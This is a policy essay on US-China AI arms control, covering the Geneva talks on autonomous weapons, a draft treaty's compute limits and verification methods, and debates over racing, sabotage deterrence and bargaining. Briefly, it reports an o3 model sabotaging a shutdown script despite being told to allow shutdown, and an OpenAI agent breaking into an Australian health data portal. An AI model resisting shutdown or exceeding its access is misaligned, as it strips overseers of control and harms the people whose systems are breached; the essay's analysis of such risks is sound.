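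The next opportunity is the summit of the Group of 20 large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump expects Xi to attend and that Russia is sending its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, instead of Putin. Other members may have little part in any decision on AI. Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026) cites sources who said in July that the United States had cut back the agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet.

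### Two more years of talks on autonomous weapons

Two days after the Shenzhen summit, a larger group of states finished a separate negotiation in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention produced the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that, before the review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that members start negotiating rules.

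The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Several formal meetings were also cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Early on 21 November, the parties agreed that a group of government experts would "elaborate" an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding.

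Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while campaigners said governments had merely postponed the decision. Both have a point. The experts' previous task was to draft elements of a possible instrument, so they are now a step closer to a treaty text, but any party can still block the result in 2028. The International Committee of the Red Cross, quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest.

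The timing raises doubts about Bessent's account. If Trump and Xi had agreed on 19 November that humans must always be involved in military decisions, the American delegation in Geneva could have supported a binding rule requiring this. Washington apparently preferred an assurance from one rival, which it could interpret for itself, to a text that 127 other states could cite against it.

### What do smaller states object to?

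Governments outside the summits complain first that great powers make decisions affecting those governments without consulting them. European leaders met in Berlin on the day of the Shenzhen declaration to show support for Ukraine, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that "a Yalta format will not bring peace", referring to the 1945 conference at which Stalin, Roosevelt and Churchill shaped postwar Europe. Putin answered that Yalta had only "codified the existing reality", but a country whose land is occupied objects to having that reality codified.

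A related fear is that powerful countries will exempt themselves. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think-tank, singled out the clause on officials' immunity, which came three years after the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Putin's arrest. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," he told reporters. The same could happen with AI if the great powers agreed to spare each other's electricity grids but left other countries' open to attack.

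In Geneva, the complaint was that a few military powers could veto negotiations on autonomous weapons, which a large majority of states wanted. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." The majority could write a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. But the United States, China and Russia never joined the landmine treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would leave out the armies that most need restraining.

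These objections apply more strongly to some rules than to others. If Washington and Beijing keep machines out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, people everywhere are safer, whether or not their governments took part in the talks. But the incident channel would warn only those two countries, and accidents can affect others. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government's health data portals. The September texts would not entitle Australia, or a country with weaker ties to Washington, to a warning.

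## Which promises about AI could be checked?

The United States and China have not agreed on any way to check the promises they have made about AI. Whether they could agree on one depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) consider two features of any technology with both military and civilian uses: how easily an outsider can tell those uses apart, and how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are harder to tell apart, and they will see more unrelated secrets when a country uses the technology more widely.

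Limits on long-range missiles were easy to check, because in the 1970s an underground silo looked nothing like a civilian launch pad, and missiles had few other uses. Civilian and military nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. But nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces, and states accepted intrusive inspections. Inspecting a shipyard would reveal many secrets, but a warship's heavy guns and armour are easy to recognise, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did without inspectors.

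Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 technologies and found hardly any agreements on those that do badly on both questions, a group they call the "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons are in this group, and American and Soviet talks on banning them failed. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the US Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that it wasn't a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspecting spacecraft could reveal too much.

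AI belongs in the dead zone too. A model that plans deliveries for a shop can plan them for an army, and its owner can switch it between the two almost at once. Inspectors would need to see a military system's inner workings to learn what it does, and that access might also expose intelligence work or commercial products. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expected controls on military AI to fail, and suggested rules on what states do rather than what they own. They sorted the technologies by their own judgement, and treaties also fail for other reasons, but the argument fits AI well.

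Most proposals for limiting AI would restrict all large-scale training, civilian and military alike, so that inspectors can measure how much computing a project uses without having to find out what it is for. The drawbacks are that states also give up civilian benefits and inspectors still see secrets.

### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft treaty of this kind in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. The treaty would require far more than a minimal ethic of coexistence, but it describes in detail what monitoring would involve.

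The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, each with a veto, and other states would join under their lead. A technical body would run the monitoring. The limits depend on how many arithmetical operations a developer uses to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is banned.
- For models that already exist, further training is banned above 10²³.
- Between 10²² and the relevant ban, developers need approval and inspectors watch the work.
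- Below 10²², anyone may train a model freely.

The ban would rule out repeating the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. States would also have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared building. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Scher and colleagues assume that each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A cluster of *N* chips therefore takes 10²⁴/(*N* × 10¹⁵) seconds to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ operations.

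| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²² | Time to reach 10²⁴ | How hard to find, in the authors' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Possibly quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |

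A hidden cluster of 100 chips could thus break the ban in four months, but it wouldn't match a large laboratory. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take the same chips more than six years.

### Where are the chips?

Under the draft, monitors would follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared building. This is possible because few companies can make these chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes a machine that the process needs. For chips already sold, each state would have 120 days to register its clusters, using sales records and compulsory reports. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

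Chip counts would miss smuggled chips and any that a state secretly made for itself. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. It projects that investigators will trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million missing. That is enough for ten clusters of the largest size in the table, so a count alone couldn't rule out a big secret project. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

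A register would also show each government who its rival's customers were and which buildings to attack in a war. The draft describes this as partly useful, because other states could then disable the chips of a state that cheated. Companies already keep sales records, but no joint register exists. Chips that securely report their own location and use are still at the research stage, and Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop versions that could withstand a skilled government.

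Large data centres are easier to find because they use so much electricity. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can pick out the substations, power lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with as few as about 10,000 H100s. Sites are harder to find when a state deliberately hides them. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of even 100,000 H100s, though hiding one that big would be difficult.

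A secret data centre could occupy an old aluminium smelter, since smelters use similar amounts of power. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting all old smelters. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal a cluster on the seabed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also proposes questioning the suppliers of specialised equipment and comparing buildings with their plans to find hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants.

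Existing satellites reveal little beyond a site's location and size. Inspections reveal more, but neither AI power has opened its data centres to the other's inspectors. The draft would give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the Executive Council must first approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it, but no member asked for such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

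### What are the chips doing?

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to learn what the chips are computing. The simplest measures only keep the hardware in place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that states could jointly monitor the gates of data centres within two years, largely using existing fences and cameras. This would catch someone carrying chips out, but wouldn't show what the remaining chips were computing.

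Slower cables between chips can prevent large-scale training while still letting people use existing models, because with the methods of 2025, training a model requires much faster connections than running a finished one. Inspectors could then look for tampering. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes checking randomly chosen chips or racks, which would limit how much inspectors see. If someone has altered 1% of the racks, a random check of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one altered rack (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), even in an enormous building. The inspectors must still recognise the alteration.

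For training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the draft adds a check of the records:

1. The developer submits its code, its data and an estimate of the operations it will use.
2. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site check that the developer uses only approved methods. Either can refuse permission.
3. During training, the technical body can ask for saved copies of the model and order a pause.
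4. Inspectors can rerun declared work to see whether the results match the records.

These steps should expose a developer that uses a forbidden method or more computing than it declared, but not undeclared training on secret chips. They also reveal more sensitive information than any other check, because code and data are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. The draft forbids inspectors to take storage devices away, but a good engineer could remember a clever method. The same conflict between transparency and security nearly stopped inspections under the 1987 missile treaty. To reduce it, the draft allows more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at military sites, though a rival would most suspect cheating there.

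Developers record their training runs, but rival governments have no tested system for checking those records. The deeper problem, according to Fujimoto and Benz, is that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can repeat, while AI researchers have no comparable way to show in advance what harm a system might do. Attempts to read a model's inner workings don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. An inspector could confirm how much computing went into a model, but not that the model was safe.

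The use of a finished model is also harder to monitor than the training of a new one. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought this mattered little because existing models didn't seem able to do much to advance AI research. Anthropic's June 2026 warning about self-improving models suggests that this gap in monitoring has become more serious.

### Staff and spies

People who work on a secret project can reveal what satellites miss. The draft would give them confidential ways to report a breach, cancel contracts that forbid such reports, and offer asylum to them and their families. Scher and colleagues rate these reports as very useful for checking on another country, whatever the size of the cluster. That rating is probably too optimistic. The Soviet Union hid the scale of its germ-weapons programme from the West for well over a decade, even though the programme had a huge staff. A state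 can make reports less likely by choosing loyal staff, telling each of them very little, and punishing the relatives of anyone who talks.

Some countries protect people who report breaches of AI law, but the United States and China have no channel between them for such reports. Either government may also see the other's offer of asylum as an attempt to recruit spies, because an informant can reveal secrets unrelated to the treaty.

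National intelligence is the method that already works at scale, and it doesn't require the rival's permission. Satellites, intercepted messages and agents can reveal a large AI project, though they may not show what a model can do. A government that learns of a breach this way may be unable to prove it publicly without exposing its source.

The draft relies on the United States and China each gathering their own intelligence, and asks each state not to hide banned work from the other's intelligence gathering or interfere with it. It permits cyber operations for this purpose, which is a serious flaw. The owner of a data centre can't easily tell whether an intruder is checking compliance or preparing sabotage, as the Volt Typhoon case showed. States could avoid this problem by relying on satellites and agreed sensors, and leaving hacking out of the treaty.

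### Do better algorithms defeat monitoring?

Sceptics argue that limits on computing will soon stop working because a small hidden cluster could do what now requires a large one. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. At the slower rate, the computing needed for an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would fall to 10²², the level at which monitoring starts, in just over four years. At the faster rate, the same fall would take less than 14 months.

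Developers can also improve a model without a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways: giving a finished model more computing time for each question, using a strong model to train a smaller one, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the computing used for the original training. For DeepSeek-V3, 1% would be 3 × 10²² operations. The draft would allow fine-tuning on that scale only with inspectors' approval.

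*The LLM Mirage* (2026) objects to the whole approach, arguing that governments count chips because they already know how to control hardware exports, although the dispute is about which uses of AI are dangerous. The objection seems right for weapons. Software that recognises a radar can be far smaller than a frontier model, so the radar-hunting swarm discussed earlier could fall below every limit in the draft.

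Scher and colleagues reply that algorithms improve because people work on them, so their treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in risky organisations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible checks, ranked by an informal judgement of costs and benefits. The technical body could also lower the limits if algorithms improved anyway.

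This reply makes chip monitoring, the strongest part of the system, depend on the research ban, the weakest. A state can't easily hide 100,000 chips, but Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might pursue a different kind of AI unnoticed. They also cite an estimate that a single idea, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. Monitoring could probably make a secret project on the scale of today's largest ones very risky for a few years. But it may miss a small one, and the size of cluster that matters will keep shrinking unless the research ban works.

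### The way in and the way out

Scher and colleagues admit that governments aren't ready for their treaty, so they describe six stages:

1. The United States and China declare that they will use AI responsibly, and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. They set up secure lines between officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most powerful systems and announce large training runs in advance.
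3. They negotiate limits and test ways to check them.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe.
6. The world builds it with those safeguards.

By early December 2026 the two governments had promised an incident channel, which resembles part of the second stage. They had not made the first stage's promise about infrastructure, which is nearly the same as the third candidate rule.

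How a state can leave also affects whether it will join. Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI's risks and benefits faster than they do in most areas of policy, so they will prefer an agreement they can leave. A government that feels trapped is also more likely to cheat. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey includes a condition for ending the whole treaty once it has succeeded, and most provide only for a dissatisfied member to withdraw.

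Finke recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances a member could leave with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If an outsider started to build one, the members could leave in time to stay ahead.

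The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft makes leaving much harder. It has no end date and requires 12 months' notice to withdraw. A departing state would have to surrender or disable its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and others could still attack its facilities if it then tried to build superintelligence. This protects the states that stay, but few governments would agree in advance to give up an entire industry if they later withdrew.

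Finke's terms are easier to sign but also easier to exploit. A member that had kept 10,000 H100s running permitted models could exceed the draft's training limit about a day after its notice expired. Finke also concedes that companies might spend the five years preparing for the end, and a known end date weakens the incentive to cooperate. A promise not to attack power grids needs much simpler terms, because a state can keep it without falling behind in AI.

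### What could rivals check under each rule?

None of the six candidate rules limits how much computing a state may use, so monitoring data centres would do little to enforce them. An AI-run cyberattack and a system that helps to decide on a nuclear launch can both use a model that has already been trained. Whether a rule can be checked depends more on whether it concerns conduct, where a breach has effects outside the state that commits it, or internal arrangements, such as who authorises a launch. Some rules concern both. The judgements below rest on the cases described in earlier sections.

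| Rule | What it concerns | What would count as a breach | Who could see it | How soon | How sure they could be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Humans decide on nuclear use | Internal arrangements | A system can order a launch without a person's decision | Insiders, and perhaps a spy | Possibly years later | Not very |
| 2. No interference with nuclear command or early warning | Conduct | Someone enters, jams or feeds false data to these systems | The victim's operators | At once for jamming, perhaps years for a quiet intrusion | Fairly sure of jamming, less sure who did it |
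| 3. No AI-run attack on vital civilian infrastructure | Conduct | AI cuts off power, water or another vital service | Everyone affected | At once for damage, perhaps years for dormant software | Very sure of the damage, less sure who did it, unsure what AI did |
| 4. No major military action started by a machine | Both | Software starts a major attack that no person ordered | Everyone sees the attack, but only insiders know what started it | At once for the attack, perhaps never for its cause | Not very |
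| 5. Warn of dangerous AI incidents | Both | A government knows of a danger to its rival and stays silent | Staff, victims and outside researchers | When the incident becomes public, if it does | Fairly sure of the incident, unsure what the government knew |
| 6. Keep dangerous capabilities from non-state groups | Both | A developer publishes a dangerous model, or guards it so badly that thieves take it | Anyone for a published model, perhaps only the owner for a theft | Within hours for a published model, perhaps only when thieves use a stolen one | Very sure of publication, unsure of theft |

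Rules on conduct are easier to check, but often only after the harm is done. Vaynman and Volpe accept this drawback because the victim can observe a breach without inspecting the attacker's systems. Wording the rules around effects would also help, as in the ban suggested earlier on cutting off civilian power by any means.

Promises about internal arrangements can't be checked in the same way. China could invite American officers to watch a launch exercise in which a person gave the order, but the officers wouldn't learn whether another system could give the order in a war, or whether engineers changed the software the next day. Such visits might still be worthwhile, because they would show each side what the other meant by human control.

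Retaliation should depend on breaches the victim can observe, such as damage to a power grid. If Washington threatened to punish Beijing for secretly automating its launch decisions, it would have to act on an intelligence estimate, and a mistaken estimate could start the crisis the rule was meant to prevent.

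## Would the leading state do better to race, to threaten or to bargain?

The United States is about seven or eight months ahead of China in AI and could check few of the promises Beijing might make in return for an American slowdown. American strategists disagree about how to use this lead. Some want to widen it and refuse all limits. Others would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance, and expect rivals to make the same threat. A third group wants to negotiate now, while Washington has something to offer.

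### Keep the lead and refuse limits

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, put the case for racing bluntly. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that:

1. The United States and China want incompatible world orders, and AI gives a state more power to shape one.
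2. China would cheat on any agreement. American law would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it.
3. Nobody could verify compliance, because peaceful and hostile uses of a model look alike to an inspector.
4. A slowdown would therefore hold back only the United States, which suits Beijing because it is behind.

They conclude that Washington should go as fast as it can and deny its adversaries chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing, software and skilled people. They cite estimates that these chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years.

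The claims about motive have the least support. Dodge and Hochberg cite no source for their statement that "Beijing intends to cheat". They also accuse China of taking the benefits of trade agreements while dodging the obligations, and support this with one article about Lucent, an American telecoms company. CAISI's tests support the claim that China is behind, but a government that is behind may want limits because it fears the leader, not only because it hopes to overtake.

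Their history is more convincing as evidence that states cheat than as support for the conclusions they draw from it. The Soviet germ-weapons programme is an extreme case of cheating. But they also recall that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing. Those governments lacked the will to act, and neither better inspections nor a refusal to sign treaties would have supplied it.

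The paper's best evidence concerns smuggling. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. This evidence counts against arms control, but also against the paper's own policy, because leaky export controls can't preserve a lead for long. Dodge and Hochberg accept that the longer half-life depends on much stricter enforcement.

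They don't estimate how much of its lead the leading state would lose under an agreement, or weigh that loss against the danger of rushing. Yet they describe an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. They call it "incredibly important" to control the spread of such technology, then recommend going as quickly as possible. They say Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of the paper that contains these figures and the argument about inspection, so that part is worth checking against its sources.

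A government may also slow its own companies without a treaty. In the journal version of their paper, Dodge and Hochberg report that a Commerce Department letter in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public release.

A better argument for a long lead is that it would let the United States be more cautious. In the model by Roussel and colleagues described earlier, a leader that is far enough ahead can pause, although the laggard then races. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, quotes Anthropic's advice to American policymakers in May "to lock in a 12-24 month lead". A lead of that length could leave time for testing that a seven-month lead doesn't. But a government that shares Trump's view that the winner of the race takes everything is unlikely to use its lead that way.

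Even if Dodge and Hochberg are right about limits on capability, their argument hardly applies to the six candidate rules. The United States could leave China's early-warning system alone and warn Beijing about a runaway program without slowing American laboratories. If China broke a rule against attacking power grids, Americans would notice the blackout.

### Threaten sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, proposed a different strategy called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They think the first state to build superintelligence will either use it to dominate the others or lose control of it, which would endanger everyone. Either way, rivals have reason to stop the project by covert sabotage, cyberattack or, at the extreme, military force. If every state expects this response, none will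 try to build superintelligence.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can devastate the other even after suffering a first strike. But a state that practises MAIM acts before its rival has attacked anyone, rather than in retaliation. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison isn't reassuring, because China, unlike Iran, could respond with nuclear weapons.

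MAIM can keep the peace only if rivals see a bid for dominance coming. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they probably would not, because chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, while a breakthrough may come from a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025. Conversely, if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, American analysts might mistake this for a secret bid for dominance.

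False alarms are a serious problem if real bids are rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival makes a bid in any given year, and that intelligence agencies spot 80% of real bids and raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Each year, the chance of a correct alarm is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%, and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.1, or 9.5%. Only about 30% of alarms would be real, so a state that acted on all of them would usually attack a rival that had made no bid. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their plan includes inspections to improve visibility. They are right about the danger, but a government that has promised to act has less freedom to wait for better information.

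The sabotage also has to work. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to bury easily, and that security at most laboratories is lax. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats an objection he made with two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, the threat would depend on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable.

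MAIM therefore works best while laboratories remain fairly easy to break into. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies a supporter of MAIM might adopt. But a laboratory that a foreign government can sabotage is also easier for criminals to steal from, which makes it harder to keep dangerous capabilities from non-state groups.

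Each side must know roughly what would provoke the other. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, which is a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation by themselves. Delaney objects that a country could approach this line so gradually that its rival never has an obvious moment to step in.

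Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can also deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas autonomous research happens inside a company, where even the staff may disagree about how much of the work the machines are doing. A treaty could at least define what counts as a violation. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) cites a proposal of that kind, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for a moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

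Finally, retaliation has to stay limited. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to begin with mild interference, so that a rival can understand the warning and negotiate before anything worse happens, but Mazarr and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." In the scenario AI Frontiers describes, a state that expects an attack once it gets close to superintelligence has reason to attack first. No two nuclear powers are known to have tried escalating sabotage against each other's AI projects, so there is no experience to show that they could stop before it became severe.

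Delaney gives rough odds for a case in which the United States leads and China makes the threats. He sees a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power to an American superintelligence. If it did, he sees a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that Washington would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen. The odds are guesses, and raising each of them to 80% would double the result.

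Delaney's choice of roles matters because a leading state is the most likely target of MAIM. MAIM's proposers seem to have had something else in mind. Their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, describes MAIM as "designed to maintain strategic advantage". Beijing could reasonably doubt that a threat with that purpose was mutual.

MAIM could support a code of coexistence, since fear of sabotage gives governments a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse. But it conflicts with the third candidate rule, which would ban AI-run attacks on vital civilian infrastructure in peacetime. Data centres that train models may also run services for hospitals and banks, and they share the public's electricity supply. A saboteur could comply with the rule by using only human hackers, but that would defeat its purpose. To make its threat credible, a state would probably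 also have to break into its rival's networks in advance, as Volt Typhoon did. Governments could change the rule to allow attacks on secret training sites, but no state would tell its rival which sites those were.

Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would disperse and protect its own so that no attack could succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. Both plans fit a minimal ethic much better than MAIM does. Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. His plan also depends on superintelligence arriving gradually, because a government that expected its rival to make a sudden leap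 might attack to prevent it, despite its promise.

### Bargain while ahead

Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks the American lead is a reason to negotiate. He compares 2026 with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union wasn't ready to discuss limits until it had caught up, but Ferguson thinks China needs to talk now because being behind exposes it to an American cyberattack. If nothing reassures Xi, he may act first, most obviously by taking control of the Taiwan Strait and with it the chipmaker TSMC. Ferguson thinks China might be able to do this without an invasion, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and daring the United States to resist.

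Washington has its own reasons to make a deal. Ferguson says the United States used up an alarming share of some munitions in Iran and has spent more on interest than on defence since 2024. He proposes that the two countries use their joint dominance to stop the spread of models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, much as the nuclear powers began trying to do with nuclear weapons in the late 1960s.

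This is close to the sixth candidate rule, and there may be little time left to adopt it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and expected open models and foreign developers to match it within six to 18 months. The six-month mark came in October.

Ferguson's claim about Beijing's fears has little direct evidence behind it. He presents it as a supposition that Xi "might reasonably entertain". He quotes only one Chinese official on the subject, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who calls for research into the risks of frontier technologies and "special protection of national strategic assets". The quotation mentions neither an American attack nor talks with Washington. Nuclear history is also a problem for Ferguson's argument, because Moscow was both behind and vulnerable when it rejected the American plan of 1946.

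Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen take a calmer view of the rivalry in *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They argue for "restraint", meaning a foreign policy with fewer military commitments rather than a limit on AI. In their view, nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure, so China's progress matters only if the gap becomes large enough to threaten the American homeland. They prefer diplomacy and trade to economic punishment, partly because China controls 98% of the world's gallium supply and can retaliate.

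Lonergan and Jensen want lighter regulation and heavy investment at home, so the United States would go on building quickly. They don't propose AI arms control, but their judgement that a rival's success is survivable adds to the case for bargaining because it makes talks less frightening. That judgement depends on nuclear deterrence, which Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence could undermine.

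*America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026) supports a looser global compact, with shared definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and plans for a joint response. Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, thinks a shared sense of threat may be enough to get rivals to negotiate, and cites cooperation on the ozone layer, infectious disease, climate change and nuclear proliferation. Of these, only nuclear proliferation directly concerned weapons, and the rules on it mainly restricted states that didn't have the bomb.

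### Why does Beijing favour talks?

Chinese leaders have given their own reasons for safety and cooperation on AI. At Davos in January 2025 the vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang, said that nobody can accelerate with confidence without working brakes, which makes safety a condition of fast development. That July the premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and warned that the technology could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Neither remark expresses fear of losing a race to superintelligence.

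Second-hand accounts of Chinese thinking agree. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not expect China to face a profound strategic disadvantage soon, and think spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Delaney says influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If these accounts are right, Beijing is less frightened than Ferguson supposes and has less reason to threaten sabotage than MAIM assumes.

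Public statements can't prove what a government wants. Dodge and Hochberg see the proposed organisation as China's attempt to write the rules, obtain technology and delay the leader. Their suspicion has some basis, since Chinese diplomats used the 2024 talks to complain about chip controls. But if Beijing mainly wanted to slow the United States, it would probably press for limits on training. Before the talks planned for November, Chinese commentators instead asked for rules on reporting incidents, which wouldn't slow anyone down.

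Washington made its 1946 offer of nuclear limits when it alone had the bomb, and China refuses such limits today although it is far behind. This record doesn't support each side's suspicion that the other wants limits only when it is behind. Governments generally like limits that protect their own strengths and restrict the other side's. An offer is therefore more convincing when the state making it gives up something it values. For example, China could offer to keep a dangerous model unpublished, or the United States could offer to stop preparing attacks on power grids.

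### Which facts would decide the choice?

Much of the dispute is about the size of the American lead. Dodge and Hochberg think strict controls could preserve an advantage in chips for most of a decade, so any delay would give up a lot. Delaney points out that the gap in ability matters more than who reaches superintelligence first. If Chinese models stay nearly as good, China is unlikely to lose its power even if the United States reaches superintelligence a week earlier. A small gap would thus weaken the case for both racing and sabotage.

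How long the lead lasts depends largely on whether AI speeds up its own development. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country that fully automated AI research could leave its rivals far behind within months or years. Mazarr expects many small steps, uneven across fields, and years more before discoveries become useful products or weapons. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, the measured gap between American and Chinese models should keep widening as American laboratories automate their research, which provides a partial test. The lag of up to nine months forecast in November is within the range Epoch AI found for earlier years, so it doesn't yet favour either view.

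It is hardest to establish how likely developers are to lose control of superintelligence. If loss of control is likely, the winner of the race gains nothing, and Delaney observes that even dangerous sabotage could seem justified to someone who thinks safety requires a long pause. But sabotage could cause a worse disaster than the one it was meant to prevent if loss of control is unlikely. The experiment with o3 is only weak evidence about this risk, since Dodge and Hochberg themselves call such tests contrived.

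Washington can agree to narrow rules without settling any of these questions. Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, argues that neither country can safely race ahead without engaging the other on the risks. The United States could follow most of the six rules without slowing its laboratories. On present evidence, it would do best to keep competing while bargaining over conduct, without threatening sabotage. A cap on training would require it to give up much more, and the case for one depends mainly on how likely loss of control is.

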